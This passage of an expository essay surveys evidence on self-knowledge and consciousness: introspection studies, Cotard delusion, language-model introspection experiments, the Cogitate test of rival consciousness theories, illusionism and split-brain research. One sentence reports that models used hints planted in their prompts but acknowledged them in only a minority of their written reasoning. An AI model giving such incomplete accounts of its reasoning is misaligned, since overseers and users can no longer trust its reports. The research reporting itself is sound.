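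More recent evidence gives more support to people's ordinary explanations of their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. The homes had nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic, which varied from one choice to the next. Afterwards people rated how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the choices. In two such studies the average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When people chose between real films, the average was 0.57.

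About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report. But the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. A group of 147 decision scientists and other experts had predicted an average of only 0.44.

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that people worked out their weights from general knowledge or by remembering their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each decider's choices to another person and paid these observers according to how accurately they identified the weights. The observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the deciders seem to have had some information that the observers lacked. The deciders were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected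 from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate.

People can also accurately report some of their motives towards others. Carlson and colleagues (2023) found that people's reported social motives closely matched the preferences revealed by their choices, and changed accordingly when an experiment altered those preferences. However, people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others.

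The two bodies of evidence are fairly consistent. Morris's participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they were choosing, and they could see every feature that the researchers varied. The people looking at stockings had no reason to consider position. So if the woman with the kettle compared several models with the prices in front of her, "I chose it because of the price" is probably right. The claim that *only* the price mattered is less certain, since she would be unlikely to know if the kettle's place on the shelf had also influenced her. A researcher could check her claim by offering her more kettles and varying the prices.

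### "I am shy"

A trait is a pattern in how someone feels, thinks and behaves over time. Other people can see much of the behaviour, so they may know some of a person's traits as well as that person does. For *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) collected self-ratings from 165 people and had each person rated by four friends and up to four strangers. To test who was right, she needed measures that did not depend on anyone's ratings. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders counted signs of nerves during the speech, such as fidgeting hands.

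People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. They and their friends were equally accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness, but the friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Vazire's explanation is that friends can't see feelings directly, and that people have so much at stake in being clever or creative that they find it hard to judge themselves fairly.

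Vanity was only part of the problem. Vazire wrote for the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves and others did the opposite, so their self-views on such traits had almost no relationship to reality. Friends were often too generous, but they still gave the highest ratings to the people who scored highest. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which pooled data on 33,033 people, also found that average self-ratings hardly differ from the ratings that other people give. Similar averages don't show that either kind of rating is accurate for an individual.

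Later studies support the general idea but differ on who judges some traits better. *Believing in one's abilities* reports that other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while both had some insight into numerical intelligence and creativity. People predict their own everyday behaviour about as well as others do. Vazire and a colleague fitted people with a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days. As she describes in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), people were better than their friends and relatives at predicting how much they would argue, but worse at predicting how often they would go to class.

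"I am shy" combines a claim about feelings with a claim about behavior. If a woman means that she feels nervous when she meets people, her word is better evidence than her friends'. If she means that she is quiet in company, her friends can judge that as well as she can, and a recording could show that she and her friends are all wrong. People can also keep an old self-image after the trait is gone, as the amnesic patient R did when he still saw himself as an introvert.

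### "I am dead" and "I feel unreal"

In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a 43-year-old woman who said she had no brain, nerves or stomach, and was only skin and bone. She also believed she did not need to eat. Psychiatrists now use the name *Cotard delusion* for such beliefs, including the belief that one is dead or does not exist. The delusion is rare and usually accompanies severe depression. When German Berrios and Rogelio Luque reviewed 100 published cases in 1995, they found depression in 89% and denial of one's own existence in 69%.

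These patients can be capable of following an argument. In the 1990s Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead interviewed a woman who was sure that she had died about two weeks earlier, perhaps of flu. When they asked, she said she could feel her heart beat and could feel hot or cold. But she reasoned that since she had these feelings even though she was dead, they could not be evidence that she was alive.

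"I am dead" is false in such a case, and a doctor can show it with a stethoscope. "I do not exist" can be known to be false without an examination, because somebody has to exist to say it. The cogito guarantees that "I exist" is true when a patient thinks it, even if she doesn't believe it. If she said "I feel dead", she might be describing her experience correctly. Some researchers think that such an experience, perhaps a loss of normal emotional response to everything around her, starts the delusion. They usually add a second problem in how she evaluates beliefs, since many people feel emotionally numb without concluding that they have died.

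*Depersonalisation* is much more common. People who have it feel unreal or detached, as if they were watching their own thoughts or body from outside. About half of adults have at least one such episode, often when exhausted or frightened, and roughly 2% have the lasting disorder at some point. They know they are real and would reject the claim "I am unreal", but "I feel unreal" is a true report, or at least the best description they can find. Some evidence for this feeling doesn't rely on what they say. In 2002, Mauricio Sierra and colleagues found that people with the disorder sweated less than others in response to unpleasant pictures.

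The philosopher Alexandre Billon argues that people with Cotard delusion have experiences much like those of people with depersonalisation, but take them at face value. If he is right, the main difference between the two groups is that people with Cotard delusion go from "It feels as if I don't exist" to "I don't exist".

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence. For depersonalisation disorder, it requires that the person still be able to tell what is real. The manual's glossary adds that a delusion is a false belief about external reality that other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept. This definition does not fit some cases well. "I do not exist" is hardly a belief about external reality, and a pathologically jealous man might be right about his wife.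 The word "delusion" mainly describes how somebody holds a belief, so whether the belief is true still has to be checked separately. A philosopher who writes "There is no self" and defends it with arguments is not deluded, even if she is wrong.

### When a language model produces "I feel"

A person who says "I am in pain" learned the word partly from her own injuries, has a nervous system like that of other people in pain, and often winces. A language model's output lacks this support. Developers train the model on human writing, which is full of first-person descriptions of feelings, so it could produce convincing descriptions whether or not it had feelings. They then train it further to give the answers they prefer, which may include denying that it has feelings or expressing uncertainty about them, so its denials and its claims to have feelings are equally weak evidence.

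Researchers have made more progress on a narrower question, whether a model can accurately report what is going on inside it. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) identified the pattern of activations for a known concept, added it while a model was processing something else, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in 2025, performed best, but even Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials.

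Models might produce such a result by detecting that something is unusual without detecting where. The models tested in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) may have done this, since they could not reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the text they were given. In a second kind of test, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple programs that saw only the input text did just as well, so the models did not need information about their hidden states to succeed.

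*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested models' reports about their internal states against four criteria from Lindsey's definition of introspection. A report had to be accurate, depend causally on the state it described, not rely on clues in the model's earlier output, and come from some internal representation of that state. The researchers altered hidden activations while keeping the visible text the same, and concluded that models process information about their internal states before answering. This is the best recent evidence for introspection in a functional sense, though it comes from an artificial task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. In one experiment it covers, models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning, much as the students failed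 to mention "ocean–moon".

All these tests concern access to information. A model that reported every one of its activations correctly would have a kind of self-knowledge that no human has, but we still wouldn't know whether any of those states felt like anything. When a language model says "I am in pain", we don't yet know whether the claim is true, and the statement itself is almost no evidence either way.

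## Claims that depend on a theory of consciousness

We can't tell whether a language model's "I am in pain" is true, partly because researchers disagree about what makes any state conscious. Their disagreement also affects claims about people. Someone who says "She's still in there" beside an unresponsive patient means that the patient still has a point of view, which is a claim about the minimal self. Some claims of this kind are well supported whichever theory of consciousness is right, but others are true on one theory and false on another.

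### What researchers agree on

Consciousness depends heavily on the *thalamocortical system*, which consists of the cerebral cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Damage to the middle of the thalamus on both sides can put a person in a coma. The cerebellum, at the back of the head below the cortex, contains about four-fifths of the brain's nerve cells, yet people who lose it remain conscious. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She had learned to walk late and slurred her speech, but she was awake and aware.

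Having many nerve cells isn't enough for consciousness, and neither is having much activity in them. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* that nerve cells stay active in deep sleep, and that they fire at maximum intensity and in synchrony during a generalised seizure. People lose consciousness in both states.

Researchers have also dropped some ideas. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that nerve cells produce consciousness by firing in sync about 40 times a second. They were looking for a *neural correlate of consciousness*, the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given experience. But later experiments found such rhythms under anaesthesia and during seizures, so they are not unique to consciousness. In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural correlate within 25 years.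 He conceded the bet in 2023.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. She was awake at times, but doctors saw no sign that she was aware of anything. Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home. Each request produced activity in the same brain regions as in healthy volunteers, and the activity lasted the full 30 seconds until the team told her to rest.

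The brain activity lasted so long that it is hard to explain as an automatic reaction to the word "tennis". Later patients gave more convincing evidence by answering yes-or-no questions, imagining tennis for one answer and their home for the other.

In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published results from 353 patients with brain injuries at six centres. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, brain scans or scalp recordings indicated that 60 (25%) followed instructions mentally. The sample was not random, so the proportion among all unresponsive patients could be higher or lower, but "If she doesn't respond, she isn't aware" is clearly false as a general rule. The tests also miss many people. Only 43 of the 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside (38%) passed them, so a failed test is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

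This work relied on the premise that someone who can follow an instruction for half a minute is conscious, which few people would deny about a human being. It did not need a theory of consciousness.

### Two theories

Dehaene and colleagues proposed *global neuronal workspace theory* in 1998. Suppose you are reading when somebody across the room says your name. Your brain may process the sound without your noticing it. According to the theory, you become conscious of it only if attention amplifies the signal enough to cause an *ignition*, a sudden jump in activity in a network of neurons with long connections. This network includes much of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. It broadcasts the information to the rest of the brain, so that you can remember your name being called, mention it or turn round. Only one item can occupy the network at a time, so you may lose your place on the page.

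Dehaene holds that being conscious of something is the same as having the information available in this way, so a machine with the right architecture could be conscious. He treats the ability to represent oneself as a further dimension of consciousness, so an animal could be conscious of a sound while knowing little about itself.

Some of the evidence comes from monkeys that looked for a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it. According to Dehaene, their visual areas responded strongly whether or not they reported the dot, but cells in the prefrontal cortex ignited only when they reported one, including when they reported a dot that wasn't there. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that feedback within the visual cortex is enough for an experience, and that frontal activity has more to do with attention and reporting. He and Dehaene would disagree about whether you were conscious of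 Block's pneumatic drill before you noticed it at noon. Dehaene's view implies that you were not, while Lamme's implies that you may well have been.

*Integrated information theory*, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from experience instead. Tononi and colleagues list features that they think every experience has. One is unity. For example, you see a whole face rather than separate left and right halves. They infer from these features that a physical system can have experiences only if its parts affect one another in a way that would be lost if you separated them. A number called Φ (phi) measures how much would be lost.

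Suppose two switches are connected so that, at each tick of a clock, each moves to the position the other was in. If you cut the connections, what one switch does next no longer depends on the other, so the pair had some integrated information (Φ). If each switch instead stays where it is at every tick, cutting the connections makes no difference, and Φ is zero.

For a larger system, you have to find the cut that makes the least difference. There are 511 ways to divide ten units into two groups, and about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> ways to divide a hundred. You also have to repeat the calculation for every set of units that might form a system. Where these sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

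Tononi's group expects this set to be mainly at the back of the human cortex, where dense local connections form something like a grid. The theory also has consequences that many people find hard to believe. A simple grid of logic gates could be slightly conscious even when all its units are inactive, and an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness no matter how intelligently it behaved.

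### The Cogitate test

Until recently, the published evidence did little to show which theory of consciousness was right. In 2022, Itay Yaron and colleagues reviewed 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of at least one of four leading theories. Yaron's team could predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support. Most of the researchers had applied a theory to their findings afterwards instead of setting out to test one of its critical predictions.

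An *adversarial collaboration* is meant to prevent this. Supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree in advance what would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example, usually called Cogitate after the consortium that ran it. Supporters of both theories helped plan it, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

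The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. The researchers used three recording methods because each has different weaknesses:

- Functional MRI, which 120 people had, shows where activity is but is slow.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which 102 people had, picks up the brain's magnetic fields. It is fast but less exact about location.
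- Electrodes inside the skull are fast and exact, but cover only some places. The 34 people in this group were epilepsy patients.

In some blocks, the participants watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object. In others, the targets were letters, so the same kinds of picture were sometimes relevant to the task and sometimes not. This helped the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing a face from activity that goes with looking for one. All the pictures were easy to see, so faint images could not explain a failed prediction.

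The two camps made these predictions:

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the brain is there information about what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must have it | The back of the cortex has the most, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing |
| How long does the activity last? | The prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture does |
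| Which areas synchronise? | Areas for faces or objects synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex | Areas for faces or objects stay synchronised with early visual areas |

To find where the information was, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Guessing would be right half the time. With electrode recordings, the program was right more than 95% of the time using the back of the cortex and about 70% using the prefrontal cortex. With functional MRI, the figures were about 75% and 60%. These results are compatible with both theories.

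The direction a face was pointing caused more trouble for the workspace theory. The program could identify it from activity in the back of the cortex with all three methods. From prefrontal activity, it could not do so with electrodes or functional MRI. With MEG it was right 35% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and even that signal may have leaked from elsewhere. The participants could see which way the faces pointed, so the workspace theory implies that this information should have been in the workspace. As Tononi's group had predicted, the program did no better when prefrontal activity was added to activity from the back of the cortex. But this does not favour their theory over the workspace theory, since a network that broadcasts information need not add any of its own.

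The predictions about timing distinguished the theories better. When a picture appeared, many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded a response. In the planned analysis, none of them recorded the predicted second response when the picture disappeared. An additional analysis found one electrode with a response at both times, but earlier than predicted. The method could detect such a pattern, because ten electrodes in visual areas showed it.

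At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. This was enough to meet integrated information theory's prediction, but only narrowly. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded specifically to faces kept responding for as long as a face was visible. Information about which way the face was pointing faded after half a second, although the face had not moved.

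Both theories failed the planned test of synchronisation. The areas for faces and objects did synchronise with early visual areas, but only briefly, and the effect was mostly an ordinary response to the picture appearing. The electrodes did not detect the predicted synchronisation with the prefrontal cortex. Using a different, unplanned measure, the researchers found brief links with the prefrontal cortex at about the right time for the workspace theory. This exploratory result is worth following up, but it doesn't change the outcome of the planned test.

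Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the most serious problem for the workspace theory was the lack of a prefrontal response when a picture disappeared, and that the most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchronisation. They did not declare either theory the winner.

### What each side said

Supporters of the workspace theory emphasised the response at the start of each picture, called ignition. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…'* counts ignition as a confirmed prediction and puts it 200 to 800 milliseconds after the picture appears, a wider window than the 300 to 500 milliseconds in the agreed predictions. Dehaene attributed the unfavourable results to the electrodes' placement and coarse measurements. He also questioned whether people experience a picture for the whole time it is on the screen,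 which both sides had agreed to assume.

Dehaene may be right about that. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the intuition of a continuous stream of consciousness is mistaken and has held the field back. If experience comes in bursts, we shouldn't expect activity to last for 1.5 seconds. But that would not explain the missing response at the end, when the screen went blank and the participants presumably noticed.

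Melanie Boly, Koch and Tononi defended integrated information theory in a reply. They accepted that the results did not support the synchronisation prediction but argued that the test was poor. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and the researchers had relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes to analyse. They also suggested that the synchronisation might occur at lower frequencies.

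The complaint about the electrodes is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the problem. However, Boly, Koch and Tononi overstated the results when they said that these supported their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. Every participant's prefrontal cortex was working during the experiment, so being able to decode a face from activity in one region does not show that the person could have seen it without the other regions.

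*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers learned more from Cogitate about the limits of their measurements than about the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a follow-up that may help with the measurements. The researchers will run similar tests in monkeys and mice, and will keep collecting data until the evidence meets a standard of strength set in advance.

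### Why both theories are still standing

The core claim of global workspace theory is that consciousness is global broadcasting, and the core claim of integrated information theory is that consciousness is integrated information. Each theory also includes a proposal about how the brain does this, and Cogitate tested those proposals. Tononi could keep his core claim and decide that Φ, the measure of integrated information, is highest somewhere unexpected in the brain. Dehaene could likewise keep his and give the prefrontal cortex a smaller role.

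Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, argues that this protection also prevents successful predictions from supporting the theory. If a failed prediction would have damaged only the proposal about the brain, a successful one supports only that proposal. Imagine a football coach who credits his training methods for every win and blames the referee for every defeat. His wins are not evidence for his methods, because he would not have counted defeats against them.

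Under probability theory, a test result can raise your confidence in a theory only if a different result would lower it. Suppose you think that a theory and its rival are equally likely to be right. The result has a 90% chance of occurring if the theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival is right. If it occurs, your confidence in the theory should rise from 50% to 60%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it doesn't occur, your confidence should fall to 20%, because the theory gave that outcome only a 10% chance, while the rival gave it 40%.

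The gain and the loss need not be the same size. Chis-Ciure accepts that a scientist may reasonably blame a failure mostly on a doubtful assumption about the electrodes and only a little on the theory's core. He asks researchers to state beforehand which part of the theory each result would count for or against. Cogitate's plan had criteria for passing and failing but did not include this information. He notes that Dehaene treated the core of the rival theory as untested but read the early prefrontal response as confirming his own theory.

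In Cogitate, then, the failed synchronisation test counts against a proposal about the back of the cortex, if the data were good enough. It doesn't refute the claim that consciousness is integrated information, and a successful prediction wouldn't have supported that claim either. It is therefore an overstatement to say that Cogitate disproved or confirmed one of the theories.

### Is integrated information theory scientific?

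In September 2023, soon after the first Cogitate results became public, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, said the label should apply until the theory as a whole was testable. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that the critics faulted Cogitate for not testing the theory's fundamental claims. They also noted that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious.

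Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that nobody could calculate Φ for a human brain, even in principle, because that would require considering every part of the brain at every scale of space and time. Researchers have found that brain activity is less complex in deep sleep than in wakefulness, but they did not measure Φ, and almost any theory would predict that result. If an inactive grid of logic gates were conscious, its consciousness would have no observable effect, and Klincewicz and colleagues compare calling the grid conscious to saying that it has a soul.

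A related argument is that for any network with feedback, an engineer could in principle build one without feedback that gives the same output for every input over a limited period. Integrated information theory implies that the network with feedback might be conscious and that the one without it is not. No test of the networks' behavior could show whether this is right.

In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply that the theory has decades of mathematical and experimental work behind it. They think the accusation reveals a crisis among researchers who assume consciousness is a kind of computation. Zimmer quotes them as saying that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to what he called an attempted excommunication, though he does not defend the theory itself. In a commentary that Scientific American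 quotes, he and Alex Gómez-Marín claim "the right to be wrong and perhaps even the duty to be bold".

Some of this dispute disappears if we stop using the word "pseudoscience". Both sides can agree that the theory's predictions about the human cortex are testable, since Cogitate tested some of them, and that nobody has tested the claim that consciousness is integrated information. They still disagree about whether anyone ever could. The critics have the better argument for now, because nobody has described an observation that would show whether a grid of logic gates is conscious. But the core of the workspace theory has a similar problem. If a machine broadcast information in the right way and someone denied that it felt anything, no further recording of its activity would show whether they were right.

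### Does the field need theories like these?

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who had both signed the case against integrated information theory, widened their criticism in an October 2026 article in the journal *Neuron*. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes their argument that the core claims of the grand theories are so vague or flexible that supporters can explain away almost any result. They point out that both theories tested in Cogitate came out largely intact. Their example of a better approach is Owen's scan of the unresponsive woman. No grand theory predicted the result, which came from asking whether a scanner could find awareness that doctors were missing.

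Seth thinks Cogitate was worthwhile because it forced the two camps to make their theories more precise. For example, anyone who defends the workspace theory now has to explain why the response it predicted when a picture disappears was missing. Goodale and Owen are right that careful experiments have told us more than the theories have about who is conscious. But Owen's method works only for patients who can understand an instruction and carry it out. To decide whether a newborn or an octopus has experiences, we need some general idea of what consciousness requires, which a theory is supposed to provide.

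In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, the philosopher Tim Bayne (2026) suggests that the word "consciousness" may not belong in science. A useful scientific term groups things that share an underlying nature, but "consciousness" may group things that have little in common, or leave out things that belong with them. He cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no equivalent of "phenomenal consciousness". In Chile, speakers of Mapudungun use a word for the mind, *rakizuam*, that also covers awareness of one's dependence on other people and on nature.

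Bayne admits that missing words prove nothing, since those languages had no word for quarks either. He thinks "Is it conscious?" could turn out to be a bad question, though he doesn't deny that strawberries have a taste. "Is it a fish?" is a bad question in the same way if "fish" includes whales. If he is right, the rival theories may be explaining different things. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility is another reason to say which kind of consciousness a claim is about.

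### The hard problem and illusionism

Suppose neuroscientists find the neural correlate of pain and can explain how a broken leg makes someone cry out, limp and remember the accident. It still seems possible to ask why this activity hurts. In 1995 Chalmers named this the *hard problem* of consciousness. He contrasted it with problems about what the brain does, such as explaining how people report their mental states, though these may still take a century of work.

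One way to argue that the problem is more than a gap in current knowledge uses an imaginary creature that philosophers call a zombie:

1. We can conceive of a creature that is physically identical to you but has no experiences.
2. If we can conceive of it in enough detail without contradiction, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts are not enough to guarantee experience.
4. So physicalism, which says that they are enough, is false.

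Many physicalists deny that conceiving of something shows it is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible. Chalmers replies that this person is imagining something else that looks and behaves like water, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 37% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 24% that they are possible, and 16% that they are inconceivable. No brain scan could decide between these views, because a zombie in the Cogitate experiment would have produced the same data as a conscious participant.

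About 62% of the philosophers said there is a hard problem, and about 30% said there is not, though some of the 62% may have meant only that consciousness is very difficult to explain. Someone can believe in the hard problem without believing in souls. When asked about consciousness itself, 33% favoured functionalism, which explains mental states by what they do, and 22% favoured dualism. Another 13% identified conscious states with brain states, 8% chose panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, and 5% chose eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists.

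*Illusionists* try to remove the hard problem instead of solving it. The philosopher Keith Frankish, who gave the view its current name, accepts that a woman with a broken leg is in pain, that she hates it and that she needs help. He denies that her pain has a private felt quality beyond the way her brain registers the injury and reacts to it. In his view, introspection misrepresents her brain states as having such a quality. If he is right, scientists would have to explain why people are so sure that this quality exists, but not the quality itself.

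An obvious objection is that pain can't be an illusion, because if it seems to hurt, it hurts. Illusionists reply using Schwitzgebel's distinction between "seems" as a report of what someone judges and "seems" as a description of what she experiences. They agree that a person in pain judges that her pain has a special quality, but say this judgement could be wrong. Their opponents find this incredible, because she appears to be aware of the quality itself and not just to have an opinion about it.

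Illusionism would become more plausible if neuroscientists could explain people's judgements about felt qualities without assuming that those qualities exist. Even then, a realist could say that the qualities exist and that the explanation had left them out. It is hard to say how many philosophers are illusionists, because the nearest option in the survey was eliminativism, and some illusionists are also functionalists and may have chosen functionalism instead. "Consciousness is an illusion" is therefore a serious philosophical position but not a scientific discovery.

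### Two claims about the self

"She's still in there" is well supported when the patient can answer questions by imagining tennis, and it would remain so whether workspace theory or integrated information theory proved correct. On the workspace theory, she must be keeping the instruction available to the systems that remember and act. Supporters of integrated information theory would expect a human cortex in that condition to have a high Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, though they do not think that performing a task is what makes someone conscious. An illusionist would agree that she is aware in the everyday sense. Even if scientists stopped using the word "conscious", as Bayne suggests, she could still understand the doctors and tell them whether she was in pain.

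The claim "A perfect simulation of my brain on an ordinary computer would have a point of view" is true or false depending on which theory of consciousness is correct. If consciousness is global broadcasting, the simulation would be conscious, because it broadcasts information just as the brain does. If consciousness is integrated information, it depends on how the computer's physical parts affect one another, and they do so very differently from nerve cells. The simulation would then have no point of view, even though it would describe its childhood and insist that it was conscious. The evidence does not yet favour either theory enough to settle whether the claim is true.

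## Claims about how many selves one person has

We usually assume that a living human brain has at most one point of view. Doubts about this come mainly from studies of patients whose surgeons disconnected the two halves of the brain. Some scientists and many textbooks have said that there are two people inside each of these patients. Researchers have been testing such patients since the 1960s, but those who know the evidence best still disagree about whether the claim is true.

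### Showing something to half a brain

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two cerebral hemispheres. In the late 1930s surgeons began cutting it to stop epileptic seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other. The operation has little effect on everyday life. Patients can drive and hold down jobs, and early researchers were baffled that they could not find anything wrong (Bayne 2008, *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*). Most patients say they feel the same as before.

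In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found out what the operation had changed. Their method relies on the brain's wiring. If you look straight at a dot, everything to its left goes to your right hemisphere, and everything to its right goes to your left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also has most of the control over the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can produce speech.

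Suppose a patient looks at a dot while an experimenter flashes the word "key" to the left of it and "ring" to the right, too briefly for her eyes to move. When the experimenter asks what she saw, she says "ring". But if she has to choose a picture with her left hand, she may pick the one of a key and ignore those of a ring and a key ring. Similarly, she can name an unseen object in her right hand but not one in her left.

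One well-known patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, but could not say why. In another test, experimenters flashed a digit on the left and asked Joe to guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to indicate higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Split-Brain* that Joe may have known the digit all along and used the pointing to help him find the word, although the exchange looks like a game between two players.

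### Invented explanations

In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenage patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to choose related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which would be useful in snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that produced this answer had received no information about the snow. Gazzaniga later called the left-hemisphere system that produces such explanations the *interpreter*.

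Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a recent example. They asked a 52-year-old woman, TJ, to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Using her right hand, she could not even arrange four blocks in a square, and after some effort she said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns, so her eyesight can't have been the problem.

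Gazzaniga and LeDoux had shown P.S. the snow, so, unlike the researchers in the nylon stocking study, they knew what had influenced the individual choice. A healthy person's left hemisphere would have received the information about the snow, so these cases don't show that healthy people invent most of their reasons.

They also do not show that P.S. was two people. A single person who could not put part of his experience into words might also invent a reason. P.S. seems to have regarded the choice of the shovel as his own, and he did not suggest that somebody else had made it.

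### Answering with the "wrong" hand

According to the textbook account, a split-brain patient cannot respond to something on the left by speaking or by using the right hand. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, reported two patients who could. Scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in both patients, and neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both noticed things anywhere in view, and they recognised an object's position, orientation and identity far more often than chance would predict. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto's team concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

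Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga offered a different explanation, *cross-cueing*, in a review the same year. One hemisphere makes the body do something that gives the other hemisphere a clue. For example, a tiny eye movement could reveal where a shape had appeared. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, defended this idea with the example of an earlier patient, L.B., who could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left but took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". His correct answers therefore didn't show that his speaking hemisphere had seen the digit.

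Cross-cueing should work better for location than for identity, because there is less to convey. Volz and colleagues say Pinto's experiments showed this pattern, with the patient able to locate things but not identify them when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere. According to Pinto's summary, the patients did recognise identity, so the two sides describe the results differently.

Pinto and two co-authors had already answered the 2017 review in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). According to Volz and colleagues, they argued that the patients pointed to a shape just as quickly when the hemispheres would have had to exchange clues. Volz and colleagues replied in 2018 that the patients had had years to become fast at exchanging clues. They also noted that Pinto's team had not published reaction times for the spoken answers, which might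 have shown a delay like L.B.'s.

Two other explanations are possible. Surgeons leave deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, and these may carry some information. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, so the right hemisphere may sometimes direct the right hand, which can make it look as if the hemispheres have combined their information when they haven't. When the patient J.W. saw "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never the food.

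In a 2020 review, de Haan and eleven colleagues from different sides of the dispute, including Pinto, Volz and Bayne, tried to establish what they agreed on. They accepted that split-brain patients can detect and locate things anywhere in view, whichever way they respond. Patients can also tell whether a line on the left would meet a line on the right if extended, but most cannot compare shapes across the midline. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was not enough to show whether these patients have one conscious mind or two. Pinto still favours one. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues argue that the operation splits automatic processes but leaves conscious ones unified.

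### What a centimetre of fibres can do

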